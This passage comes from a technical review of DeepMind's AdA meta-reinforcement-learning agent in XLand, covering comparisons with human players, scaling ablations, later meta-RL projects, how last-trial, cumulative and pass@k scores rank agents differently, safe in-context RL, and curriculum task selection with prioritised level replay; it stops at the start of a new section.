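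The comparison with people used 30 hand-made single-player tasks and 100 human players. Each player first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and mechanics of XLand. People can't wipe their memory between episodes, so each player attempted each task in only one episode, which had 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. The order of tasks differed between players to average out anything they carried over between tasks. Technical problems spoiled 3.4% of the 3,000 episodes, which left about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

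Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few trials. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also divided each group's scores by that group's own maximum. Doing so removes any overall difference in level, whether from lag or from skill. The rescaled scores can therefore show that AdA and people improve at a similar rate, but not that they are equally good at the tasks.

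The human players also saw a much sharper image (800 × 600 pixels) than AdA did and had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each trial. AdA had trained in XLand for a very long time, while people had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of handling objects elsewhere. Some results on individual tasks reflect this. AdA solved a version of the Small Workstation task that people could not, probably because it requires delicate handling of eight objects on a high plateau. However, people solved the Spacer Tool task, which AdA could not.

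The team also let an expert agent control the avatar in the first trial while AdA watched through its own camera. AdA had never trained with such demonstrations, but its median score in later trials was higher with them than without them. The score was still below the expert's. AdA usually learned solutions that involved one or two rules. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of the steps and go back to exploring.

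AdA showed a bias in two tasks that differed only in their goal. In both, it had to choose between a path on the left to a black cube and a path on the right to a yellow cube. Without a demonstration, it did worse when the goal was the yellow cube. Training had apparently left it with a preference for black cubes or for turning left, and seeing the correct path demonstrated once largely overcame this.

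### What the adaptation depended on

To find out which parts of the method mattered, DeepMind retrained the agent with one part changed at a time. Most of these comparisons used one training run per version. The team considered this sufficient because five runs of a smaller AdA gave similar results, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score.

The agent's ability to adapt depended heavily on its type of memory. Of three networks with 76 million parameters each, the Transformer-XL performed best. A plain recurrent network, the kind that had worked for mazes and levers, failed to adapt in XLand, but adding attention to it recovered most of the Transformer-XL's performance. The plain network therefore seems to have lacked the ability to look up particular past moments.

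A longer memory also helped. Scores in five-trial episodes kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five trials last at most 1,500 steps. According to the team, the 1,800 steps are partly theoretical, because the oldest information survives only in the traces it has left on later activity. A transformer can more easily use steps that it has stored directly.

More training tasks helped too. Agents trained on the full pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games), and the difference was greater for the larger of the two models tested. A large network can apparently overfit even to 200 million tasks, at least when they come from only 4,000 worlds.

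To test the effect of model size, the team trained seven versions with 6 million to 265 million transformer parameters. Larger models scored higher, particularly on the tasks where the agents did worst, and the results fell roughly on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. The team takes this as a sign of a power law over "two to three orders of magnitude". But the largest model is only 44 times the size of the smallest, which is less than two orders of magnitude and a narrow range for a long extrapolation.

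The lines were steeper for episodes with more trials, which the team takes to mean that size helps adaptation more than it helps first attempts. The scale complicates this interpretation because it shows proportional reductions in the gap to a score of 1, so an increase from 0.80 to 0.88 looks steeper than a larger increase from 0.50 to 0.60.

In the two-player setting, a larger agent did better only with distillation. When trained from scratch, an agent with 265 million transformer parameters did worse than one with 23 million. With a teacher for the first four billion frames, the larger agent clearly did better. The teacher's extra experience doesn't fully explain the benefit of distillation. When teacher and student were the same size and the team counted the experience of both, the student still did much better than an agent trained alone for the same total. The team suspects that agents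 form poor internal representations early in training and struggle to unlearn them.

### Whether scale and variety are enough

These results support the claim that larger networks with longer memories, trained on more tasks, adapt better to new XLand tasks. Four of the team's results count against the stronger claim that scaling up the model and the variety of tasks would eventually produce open-ended capability.

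DeepMind also trained agents in an empty room, with the same goals, objects and rules but no terrain, and added 5,000 starting arrangements to keep the number of tasks high. Performance there fell once the transformer grew beyond 42 million parameters, whereas with 4,000 varied worlds it kept rising up to at least 75 million. The two sets of agents had different teachers, and the team says it can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the terrain. If the result holds, having many tasks doesn't make up for a lack of variety in what they require. That would fit the idea that scale isn't enough on its own and has to grow together with variety.

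The main comparisons gave every model the same number of training steps, but each step takes more computation for a larger model. When the team gave every model the same total computation, the best size was about 57 million parameters, and larger models did worse. The table shows how many steps each model could take under two ways of counting computation.

| Transformer parameters | Steps, counting all computation | Steps, counting weight updates only |
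|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 97 billion | 92 billion |
| 23 million | 44 billion | 76 billion |
| 57 million | 23 billion | 58 billion |
| 169 million | 9 billion | 32 billion |
| 265 million | 5 billion | 23 billion |

In the first count, the largest model had trained for only five billion steps, four billion of them with the teacher's guidance, so its poor result is no surprise. Most of its computation went into choosing actions during play, which the team suspects its software did inefficiently. When they counted only the computation for weight updates, larger models still did better, though by a smaller margin than in the main comparisons. The optimum of 57 million parameters is therefore specific to this budget and this software, but it does show that larger models did better in the main comparisons partly because the extra computation they need was not counted.

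The third result is that agents kept adapting for longer when they trained on longer episodes. Agents that trained on episodes of up to 6 trials stopped improving after 13 trials. DeepMind then raised the training maximum to 24 trials and extended the agent's memory from 1,800 to 7,200 steps. The memory stored only every fourth step, after a small recurrent network had summarised the steps in between. The new agent kept adapting in episodes of more than 30 minutes. The longer training episodes made the most difference, and the longer memory didn't help without them.

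The limit moved when the training changed, which is good news for the method. It also means that AdA learned to adapt over roughly the horizon it had trained on, and somewhat beyond it, rather than learning a procedure that keeps working for as long as it has attempts left.

The Spacer Tool task is the most informative of the four. Two objects have to end up close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the agent must push them with a third object. The shapes and the kinds of rules are all familiar from training, but using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand's random tasks, and AdA never found this solution. Adding more tasks from the same generator might not help much, since nearly all of them would reward the same few behaviours.

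AdA also did not use its knowledge of how many trials it had. Its first-trial scores were almost identical in episodes of one trial and episodes of eight. An ideal agent would sometimes explore more when it has more trials left, as in the example of the safe fifth lever. XLand may have few tasks where extra exploration helps. The training may also have discouraged such exploration, because AdA learned from the reward in every trial and discounted later rewards.

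### Later work

XLand is not public, so researchers outside DeepMind can't rerun these experiments. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built *XLand-MiniGrid*, an open version in a flat grid world with similar rules, chains and dead ends. It runs at millions of steps per second on ordinary research hardware.

Their baseline agent's total reward over 25 trials, measured on 4,096 tasks, stayed far from the best possible, especially on the harder tasks. On one of the most varied sets, they continued training for a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA had, and performance still fell well short. When they left some types of goal out of the training, the agent did much worse on those goals than on familiar ones, even in the simplest set of tasks.

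The trillion-step run is not a failed replication of AdA, because its baseline was a plain recurrent network without distillation, and the agent had to discover its goal as well as the rules. DeepMind had already found that a plain recurrent network fails to adapt in XLand, so the run mainly confirms that experience alone doesn't make up for the missing parts. The test with new types of goal is more worrying, because AdA never faced one like it. AdA's test tasks recombined goals and relations from its training tasks.

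Most of the large projects of 2025 and 2026 took a different approach. *Vintix* (2025) used algorithm distillation to train one model on tasks from several domains, but its performance on unfamiliar tasks remained limited. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and trained it to predict an expert's actions. They trained the 928-million-parameter model on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, simulated driving and the heating of buildings, and held back 46 more tasks for testing.

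On the scoring scale, a random policy gets 0% and the expert gets 100%. With examples of expert play in its context, the model scored between 78% and 102% on unfamiliar tasks in four of the ten domains. In eight domains, it did about as well without examples as with them. It did worse without them in the other two, which involve manipulation by robot arms and hands.

The results in the eight domains are weaker evidence of adaptation than they look. A model that does equally well with and without information about the task may have explored efficiently, or it may not have needed the information. On the training tasks in four domains, the model was close to the expert from the first trial, so it had little left to learn. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that the model's ability to explore is limited. They also show that its action probabilities narrow as the context grows, which they consider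 consistent with posterior sampling. This check is much looser than the ones that small models of this type failed in Chen and colleagues' tests.

The project supports part of the case for AdA, namely that a larger model and broader data can improve results on unfamiliar tasks. It can't confirm the rest. The model learned from recordings of experts and never practised exploring. It also needs a separate input and output module for each group of tasks with the same sensors and controls, so it can't act in an entirely new domain. Its 209 tasks are far fewer than AdA's 25 billion, although driving a car and heating a building differ more than any two games in XLand.

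*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) returns to an approach closer to AdA's, training a language model by reinforcement learning over several attempts at each task. The model trains on tasks such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then is tested on others such as Mastermind and mazes. Testing on games that were absent from training is stricter than drawing training and test tasks from the same generator.

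None of these projects examines what happens when a task changes partway through an episode, and AdA never faced such a change. Run and Ding argue that good scores on new tasks do not show that an agent can recover from one, and that this still needs to be tested at larger scale.

Progress since AdA is also hard to measure. Hoppmann and Scholz complain that papers on meta-RL use different tasks and performance measures, and often don't define the measures clearly. For example, a score of 100% for Vintix II means matching an expert trained for the task, while a score of 1 for AdA means matching a fine-tuned copy of itself in the last trial.

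## What the score on the last trial measures

DeepMind's scores for AdA, including those in the comparison with people, count only the reward from the last trial of each episode. An agent can fail every earlier trial without lowering its score. Other researchers add up the reward from all the trials, measure the improvement from the first to the last, or check whether any trial succeeded. These measures can rank the same agents differently, and the best behaviour under one can be a mistake under another.

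### The last-trial score

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the score of an agent that has k trials at a task is

S_k = R_k / N

where R_k is the reward in trial k and N is the normaliser, an estimate of the most reward an agent could earn in one trial. DeepMind measured S_k for k = 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, with separate episodes for each value.

The AdA paper argues that this score shows whether an agent has balanced exploration and exploitation well. An agent that explores too little reaches the last trial without a good solution, and one that explores too long is still searching when the last trial begins. If the agent can adapt, S_k should rise with k. In the four-lever task, where one lever pays 1 in every trial of the episode and the others pay nothing, the adaptive agent has S_k = k/4 up to k = 4.

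S_k, the score on the last trial of a k-trial episode, can differ from the score on trial k of a longer episode. An agent with eight trials might sensibly spend the third one exploring, but in a three-trial episode it should use the third to exploit what it has found. Measuring S_k at DeepMind's six values of k takes 32 trials per task, whereas a single 13-trial episode would give a score for every trial from 1 to 13. The single long episode is a fair substitute only if the agent behaves the same way however many trials it has left.

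### The alternatives on four levers

*Cumulative reward* is the sum R_1 + … + R_k. *Adaptation gain* is the score in the last trial minus the score in the first. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is common in tests of language models that write code. The table shows all of these for seven agents in the four-lever task with k = 4.

| Agent | Last-trial score | Cumulative reward | Adaptation gain | Pass@4 |
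|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls lever 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pulls at random | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Pulls levers 1 to 4 in turn, whatever happens | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeats a success, forgets failures | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Tries three different levers, then uses the answer | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Repeats a success, remembers failures | 1 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Knows the answer beforehand | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

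The first two agents are fixed policies, and the second-to-last is the adaptive agent from the earlier example. Its success probabilities in the four trials are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which add up to 2.5.

An agent can score 1 on the last trial because it already knew which lever gives the reward. Another can get the same score by finding that lever during the episode, even if it keeps trying new levers until the last trial. A high last-trial score therefore shows that an agent could do the task by the end, but not whether it learned to do so during the episode or how much reward it missed along the way.

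Cumulative reward distinguishes these three agents, but it combines the effects of learning and prior knowledge. An agent could receive a hint before each episode and always follow it. If the hint is right 62.5% of the time, the agent's average cumulative reward is 2.5, the same as the adaptive agent's, even though it learns nothing from its trials.

Adaptation gain identifies the agents that improved. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, used an early version of it on a grid world where the effects of the coloured tiles change from task to task. They expected a good meta-learning algorithm to show a large gap between its performance before and after adapting. Sensibly, they also reported the performance after adapting by itself, because gain alone can't distinguish the best and worst agents in the table, which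 both have a gain of 0.

An agent can also increase its gain by doing worse at the start. If the agent that knows the answer deliberately pulls a wrong lever in the first trial, its gain is 1, higher than the adaptive agent's. A more realistic problem is that when further training improves an agent's first attempts, its gain may shrink even though it learns as well as before.

Pass@k makes sense when someone can check every attempt and keep one that works, such as a program that passes its tests. It measures adaptation poorly, because the agent that pulls the levers in turn gets a perfect score even though it ignores every result and has only a 25% chance of success in the last trial. Pass@k also rewards variety for its own sake. The two fixed policies earn the same reward on average, but the random one has a pass@4 of 1 − (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.68, compared with 0.25 for the one that always pulls lever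 1.

The whole curve of S_k over k is more informative than any single number. It rises from 0.25 to 1 for the adaptive agent, stays at 1 for the agent that knows the answer and stays at 0.25 for a fixed policy. But when two curves cross, it is unclear which agent is better. When the AdA team used the curve to choose training settings, it ranked one agent above another only if the first agent's median score was at least as high for every k and higher for some k. If neither agent met this condition, the two tied. The team chose this rule to avoid weighing a better first attempt against better learning later.

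Even the whole curve leaves out what happened before each last trial. An agent that tries a new lever in every trial but the last has the same curve as the adaptive agent, and only their cumulative rewards differ.

### How the measure changes the best first move

In the plain four-lever task, the adaptive agent achieves the best last-trial score and cumulative reward possible without prior knowledge. No single strategy maximizes both measures if the agent has two trials and the safe fifth lever from the earlier example, now paying 0.5 instead of 0.3.

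An agent that plays safe earns 0.5 in each trial. Suppose it tries an unknown lever first instead. It finds the winning lever with probability 1/4 and earns 1 in the second trial. If it doesn't, each of the other three unknown levers pays with probability 1/3, so it should take the safe 0.5. Its expected last-trial score is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.625

which is better than 0.5. Its expected reward in the first trial is only 0.25, though, so its cumulative reward is 0.875, compared with 1 for playing safe. The best agent by last-trial score explores, while the best agent by cumulative reward never touches an unknown lever.

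Exploring first is better by last-trial score but worse by cumulative reward whenever the safe lever's reward, s, is between 0.4 and 1. If s is at least 1/3, exploring gives an expected last-trial score of 0.25 + 0.75s, which is higher than s whenever s is below 1. It gives an expected cumulative reward of 0.5 + 0.75s, which is higher than the 2s from choosing the safe lever twice only if s is below 0.4. At s = 0.99, an agent that maximizes its expected last-trial score gives up an expected 0.74 in the first trial to gain 0.0025 in the second.

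With more trials, the last-trial score and the cumulative reward agree again on which strategy is better, because the agent can use a discovery more often. If the safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 per trial, exploring and playing safe both give a cumulative reward of 1.5 over three trials. Over four trials, exploring gives 2.5 and playing safe gives 2.

The example also shows that adaptation gain is ambiguous. In the two-trial episode, the exploring agent improves from 0.25 to 0.625, a gain of 0.375. But if it had only one trial, it would play safe and score 0.5, so having a second trial raises its final score by only 0.125. The other 0.25 of the gain comes from the agent accepting a lower score on the first trial in order to explore. The AdA paper measures adaptation by comparing scores from episodes of different lengths, which gives the smaller and more sensible figure.

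Research on lever tasks makes the same distinction using *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best lever. Cumulative regret is the total loss over all pulls, and simple regret is the expected loss from the final choice alone. As *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) explains, poor choices before the last step add nothing to simple regret, so an algorithm that minimises it can explore freely until then. In the four-lever task, the last-trial score is 1 minus the simple regret.

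With noisy rewards, the conflict between the two aims doesn't go away as the number of pulls grows. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the tighter the limit on cumulative regret during exploration, the larger the smallest achievable simple regret. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the relation as

r_n ≥ exp(−C R_n)

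where r_n is the simple regret after n pulls, R_n is the cumulative regret and C is a positive constant. To become very sure which of two similar levers is better, an agent has to keep pulling the worse one, and every such pull costs something. An agent that avoids these costs will be less sure at the end.

Meta-RL researchers disagree about which aim to train for. Beck and colleagues' objective leaves out the reward from the first K trials, and last-trial scoring is the extreme case, where K covers every trial but the last. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead counts the reward an agent earns while it adapts. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) sets aside the first trial for exploration and counts only the later ones. Stadie and colleagues' variant of RL² lets the agent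 see its rewards in the exploratory trials but treats them as zero when updating the weights. Some recent methods for language models also train for success on the final attempt.

An agent can therefore score low on the last trial because it was trained for a different objective. In the two-trial example, an agent that plays safe scores 0.5 instead of 0.625. Playing safe may be the right choice for cumulative reward, so the lower score doesn't show that the agent can't learn.

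### Why AdA did not explore more when it had more trials

AdA trained on the reward from every trial, but DeepMind scored it only on the last. Its inputs included the number of trials left, yet its first-trial scores were almost the same whether it had one trial or eight.

Equal scores show that AdA wasn't giving up a noticeable amount of reward in the first trial to earn more in later ones. Its behavior could still have differed, since it could have explored without lowering its reward.

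According to the AdA team, this behaviour may be optimal in XLand 2.0, or the training may have discouraged sacrificing early rewards by counting every trial and discounting later rewards.

The way DeepMind generated the tasks supports the first explanation. An agent in XLand usually earns nothing until it reaches its goal, so it has no safe reward to give up by exploring. If it doesn't know which objects to combine, trying a combination is the best move whether it has one trial or eight. Two of the hand-made tasks show this. In Two Doors, the goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the agent has time to reach only one. In 3 Spheres Jumbled, the agent can reach only one of three spheres, and holding the right one creates the goal object. In both tasks, the agent has to guess in the first trial, however many trials follow.

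Another hand-made task, Crafting Tree with a hidden shortcut, does have something like a safe lever. The agent can create the goal object by following a chain of visible rules, but a hidden rule would let it finish sooner. It should probably follow the visible chain if it has only one trial, but with eight it has time to look for the shortcut first. However, the comparison of first trials used only generated tasks, and the extra rules that the generator adds are dead ends rather than shortcuts, so these tasks were poorly suited to detecting exploration that sacrifices reward.

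In the second explanation, the discounting seems more important than the fact that every trial counted. Even when every trial counts, exploration is worthwhile if the episode is long enough, as the safe-lever example shows with four trials. Discounting can remove this incentive. If a reward one trial later is worth d times as much as a reward now, exploring over those four trials beats playing safe only when d is above about 0.66.

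AdA's discount applied at every step and did not reset between trials. A trial in XLand lasts between 75 and 300 agent steps. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 75 steps later would be worth 0.47 as much as an immediate one, and a reward 300 steps later 0.05 as much. A small per-step discount can therefore give rewards in the next trial almost no weight.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) argues for a third possibility, which is that meta-RL fails to learn this kind of exploration even when it would increase the total reward. Early in training, an agent can't reliably use what it discovers. Over four trials with the 0.5 safe lever, an agent that tries unknown levers but ignores the results earns 1 on average, while one that always plays safe earns 2. Training therefore teaches the agent to stop exploring, so it never gets the practice it needs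 to exploit a discovery.

Norman and Clune tested this with a task of 100 pulls in which the first lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 0 on average. The best lever usually gives more than 0.5, so an agent should search for it. Four of five RL² training runs learned to pull only the safe lever and scored exactly 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling and 127.7 for Norman and Clune's own method. When they changed the safe lever's reward to 0, RL² explored and did well. Only the immediate reward given up by exploring had changed, so this is good evidence that having to give up that reward caused the failure.

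First-Explore trains two policies. One maximises the reward in its own trial, and the other collects information that will help the first do so. The exploring policy is not trained on the reward from its own trials, so a poor exploiting policy does not discourage the agent from exploring. After training, a search finds the number of exploratory trials that gives the highest total reward.

Norman and Clune suggest that AdA's success might depend on tasks that don't require an agent to sacrifice reward in one trial to do better in later ones. Their claim that AdA always maximised the current trial's reward is too strong, because the comparison of first-trial scores shows only that extra trials didn't change those scores. But their suggestion about the tasks is reasonable, and DeepMind's results can't confirm it or rule it out.

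The first explanation is probably enough to account for the result on XLand's generated tasks. But it gives no reason to expect AdA to explore when a safe alternative exists, and both the discounting and Norman and Clune's experiment are reasons to doubt it. A direct test would put safe alternatives into both the training and test tasks, then compare agents trained on all the rewards with agents trained only on those from the last trial.

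### What exploration costs

Ignoring losses during exploration is realistic in some settings. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) defends doing so when the learner has a fixed experimental period before it puts its policy to use, and recommends other algorithms when those losses matter. A company that tests its robot cook in a laboratory kitchen may not care how many dinners the robot ruins there, as long as it cooks well once a customer has it. If the robot learns in the customer's kitchen, her dinners are at stake, and a measure such as cumulative reward would suit her better.

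Mistakes can cause damage as well as lose reward. In XLand, the reset restores whatever a dead end has destroyed, so AdA can learn from such a mistake and still get a perfect last-trial score. A robot that breaks a pot in a real kitchen has no such reset. Its last-trial score would include some of the damage, because it would have one pot fewer for its final dinner, but would leave out damage that doesn't affect the dinner, such as a burnt curtain.

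Suppose that in the two-trial example, one of the losing levers also breaks something when pulled, and the agent doesn't know which lever it is. Trying an unknown lever first raises the expected last-trial score by 0.125 but has a 1/4 chance of causing the damage. If the damage is worse than losing 0.5 of reward, the agent should play safe, even if nobody cares about the reward in the first trial. An agent that maximizes only its last-trial score would explore however bad the damage is.

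First-Explore has the same weakness. Norman and Clune warn that its exploring policy does not act to avoid negative rewards, so penalties for unsafe actions have little effect on it. Their example is a robot chef that tries a new recipe and endangers people or damages the kitchen despite the penalties. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the exploring policy.

Cumulative reward doesn't fully solve the problem either. It includes damage only if the reward function does, and then enough successful dinners can make up for a fire. An alternative is to keep reward and harm apart. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a cost as well as a reward for each action, and a budget δ for the cost. The aim is to

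maximise E[G_1 + … + G_k], subject to E[C_j] ≤ δ for every trial j

where G_j is the total reward in trial j and C_j is the total cost. An agent that stays within the budget in the last trial but exceeds it in the first has failed. They argue that agents which learn during use have to be safe while they learn, and not only once they have finished. The limit applies to the expected cost, however, so a rare disaster can fit within the budget if most trials cost very little.

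In later work by the same group, reward and safety pull in opposite directions. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a correction called A-Lag to an agent that learned by algorithm distillation. A part of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the correction makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. Its strength depends on a multiplier λ, which changes after each trial:

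λ_(j+1) = λ_j + η (C_j − B) / B_max

where B is the budget, B_max is the largest budget for that environment and η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier also has to stay between zero and a fixed maximum. If a trial costs more than the budget, the agent is more cautious in the next one. The network's weights stay the same throughout.

Kwon and colleagues compared the agent with and without the correction in five environments, including a grid world with hidden obstacles and simulated robots with hidden speed limits. The correction reduced the average cost per trial in all five but also reduced the average final return in four. In those four, the agent without the correction would have scored higher on final return alone, even though it was more dangerous.

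The correction may also come too late to prevent irreversible damage. The multiplier starts at zero and rises only after a trial has gone over budget, so the first trial has no extra protection. The method can help a robot that keeps bumping into furniture, but not one that sets fire to the kitchen in its first trial. The network also predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can miss that an action will lead to damage later. Kwon and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget.

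## Finding tasks at the edge of an agent's ability

DeepMind used the last trial both to choose AdA's training tasks and to score the finished agent. It ranked candidate tasks by *fitness*, a number for how useful a task is for training the current agent, based on the agent's prediction errors in the last trial. Selecting tasks this way improved training. But fitness is an unreliable measure of what an agent can do, and tasks selected by one agent's fitness are an unfair test for comparing it with other agents.

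### Why random tasks waste training

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the agent expected. An agent that fails at a task in every attempt gets the same reward whatever it does, so it can't learn which actions are better. An agent that succeeds every time has little left to gain. The robot cook would learn nothing in a kitchen where the pots are always out of reach, and little from cooking another dinner in a kind of kitchen it has mastered.

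Most random XLand tasks fall at one of these extremes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares the useful tasks, those at the edge of the agent's ability, to the "zone of proximal development", psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner is nearly ready to do.

Such tasks also become rarer in a random sample as the agent improves. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), therefore makes new tasks by slightly changing ones with high fitness, for example by adding or removing a wall in a maze. This works if similar tasks have similar fitness. DeepMind instead filtered random draws from its pool of 25 billion tasks, using two selectors.

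### The no-op filter

A *no-op* policy does nothing at all. For each candidate task, DeepMind ran the agent for ten episodes of one trial each, and did the same with the no-op policy. AdA trained on the task only if the results met four conditions:

1. The no-op policy never earned more than a set limit, since otherwise the reward would come for free.
2. The agent did well in at most five of its ten episodes, where doing well means earning a reward of at least 0.4 times the length of the trial.
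3. The agent's results differed from those of doing nothing. It had to beat the no-op policy's best result at least once, or fall below its worst result at least three times.
4. The agent's best and worst results differed from each other.

The last two conditions required differences of only 0.01 times the trial length. The limit in the first condition was 1.1 times the trial length, which no policy could exceed if an agent can earn at most 1 per unit of time, so the other three conditions probably did all the filtering.

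After a task passed, AdA played it for 30 episodes with the full number of trials. But the filter used only single trials, so it selected tasks at the edge of what the agent could do on its first attempt, which can differ from what it can do after adapting. Suppose the adaptive agent from the four-lever example picks its first lever at random. It has nothing left to learn, but it succeeds in the first trial only a quarter of the time, so the task would pass the filter in about 92% of tests. The filter would also reject a task that the agent always fails at first but solves later in the episode.

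### Prioritised level replay

The other selector, *prioritised level replay* (PLR), dates from 2021. "Level" is the usual word for a task in this literature. PLR keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest fitness found so far, and DeepMind's archive held up to 1,000. At each draw, the method does one of two things:

- With probability p, it picks a task from the archive, and the agent trains on it.
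- Otherwise, it draws a new task at random and measures its fitness without training on it. If the new task has a higher fitness than the lowest in the archive, it goes in, and the lowest drops out once the archive is full.

DeepMind set p to 0.2, so four of every five draws only tested a candidate. The standard for entry changes with the contents of the archive, whereas the no-op filter uses fixed thresholds. A task can stay in the archive as long as its fitness remains high.

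A task's fitness becomes outdated because the agent keeps changing after the measurement. PLR therefore sometimes picks a task just because it hasn't come up for a long time. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the usual formula for the probability of picking task i:

P(i) = (1 − s) × w_i / Σw + s × a_i / Σa

where a_i is the time since the task was last used and s is the weight on this staleness, which DeepMind set to 0.2. The weight w_i is (1/rank_i)^(1/β), where rank 1 is the task with the highest fitness and β controls how strongly the method favours the top of the list. With three tasks, β = 1 and no staleness term, the probabilities are about 55%, 27% and 18%. Using ranks prevents one task with an enormous fitness from taking over the training.

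### Regret and the error that stands in for it

Fitness in PLR is an approximation of regret, which here means the expected reward of the best possible policy on a task minus that of the present agent:

regret = U(π*) − U(π)

Regret is a better way to choose tasks than low reward because some tasks are impossible. Neither the agent nor the best policy gets any reward on an impossible task, so its regret is zero. A method that picked the tasks with the lowest reward would fill the archive with impossible ones.

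Regret also has a theoretical justification, which Parker-Holder and colleagues trace to work from 2020. The argument treats training as a game in which a teacher picks tasks to maximise the agent's regret while the agent learns to reduce it. If the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy, the agent's largest regret on any task is as small as possible. Under suitable conditions on the rewards, the agent can then solve every solvable task. In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium.

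The larger problem is that calculating regret requires the best policy for each task, which nobody has. DeepMind used the *temporal-difference error* (TD error) instead. At every step, AdA estimates its future reward, v̂. The error is the difference between that estimate and a slightly better-informed one from the next step:

δ_t = r_t + γ v̂_(t+1) − v̂_t

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the robot cook expects 10 more points this evening, opens a cabinet, finds it empty and now expects only 4. It earned nothing for that step, so without discounting the error is 0 + 4 − 10 = −6. DeepMind used the absolute value, so good and bad surprises count equally.

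The reasoning is that an agent with large TD errors hasn't yet learned the task and so probably isn't playing it well. TD error is only loosely related to regret, and the AdA team points out that it typically grows as an agent earns more reward. The team also tried two fitness measures based on AdA's internal model of what will happen next. One compared the value the model predicted for the next state with the agent's estimate once it got there, and the other compared action probabilities in the same way. The value-based measure did worst. The one based on action probabilities did as well as the TD error in 13-trial episodes but worse with a single trial, so the team kept the TD error.

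### Why only the last trial counts

PLR was designed for single attempts, so DeepMind had to decide which errors to count when an agent gets several trials. Counting only those in the last trial gave better results than using the first trial or the average of all trials. The team's explanation is that errors in early trials are a normal part of exploration. An agent trying an unknown combination of objects can't predict the result, however good its strategy. Large errors in the last trial are more likely to mean that the agent still hasn't solved the task after having time to adapt.

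The four-lever task illustrates this. Suppose the adaptive agent, which remembers its failures, knows its exact chance of success in each trial. If we count only the current trial's reward, the agent's error is the difference between that reward and its chance of success. In the first trial, the chance is 1/4, so the error is 3/4 a quarter of the time and 1/4 otherwise, which averages 0.375. The table compares this agent with one that repeats a success but forgets its failures.

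| Average error in | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers failures | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Forgets failures | 0.375 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The agent that remembers its failures plays perfectly, but its errors are as large as the other agent's in the first trial and larger in the next two. Only the last trial shows which agent still has room to improve.

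This depends on the episode being long enough. If it has only one or two trials, the perfect agent is still guessing in the last one, and its last-trial fitness is 0.375 or 0.333. DeepMind found the same pattern in XLand, where episodes with fewer trials tended to have higher last-trial fitness.

### Making fitness comparable between tasks

XLand tasks differ in the length of their trials, and training episodes differ in the number of trials. Without a correction, the archive would fill with tasks that have long trials or short episodes. DeepMind made two adjustments. The first divides the total error in the last trial by the number of steps:

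f̃_k = (sum of the errors in trial k) / (number of steps in trial k)

The second compares this average with those of other tasks at the same trial number:

f_k = (f̃_k − μ_k) / σ_k

where μ_k and σ_k are the running mean and standard deviation of f̃_k over all the tasks evaluated.

The adjustments can change which task the archive prefers, as these invented figures show.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
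| Number of trials, k | 1 | 6 |
| Steps in the last trial | 75 | 300 |
| Total error in the last trial | 15 | 30 |
| Error per step | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mean and deviation for that trial number | 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.08 and 0.02 |
| Normalised fitness | −1 | +1 |

Task B has the higher total error, but only because its trial is four times as long. Task A has the higher error per step. But agents usually have larger errors in a first trial than in a sixth, and A's 0.2 is low for a first trial while B's 0.1 is high for a sixth. Task B therefore has the higher normalised fitness, which reflects the agent's unusual uncertainty after five earlier attempts rather than the length of the trial.

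Normalised fitness can't show whether an agent has improved during training, because its zero point shifts with the agent's recent errors. A value of +1 means only that the error is high compared with recent errors at the same trial number. If the agent's errors halved on every task, the means and deviations would eventually halve too, and its normalised fitness would return to where it started.

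### What the selectors achieved

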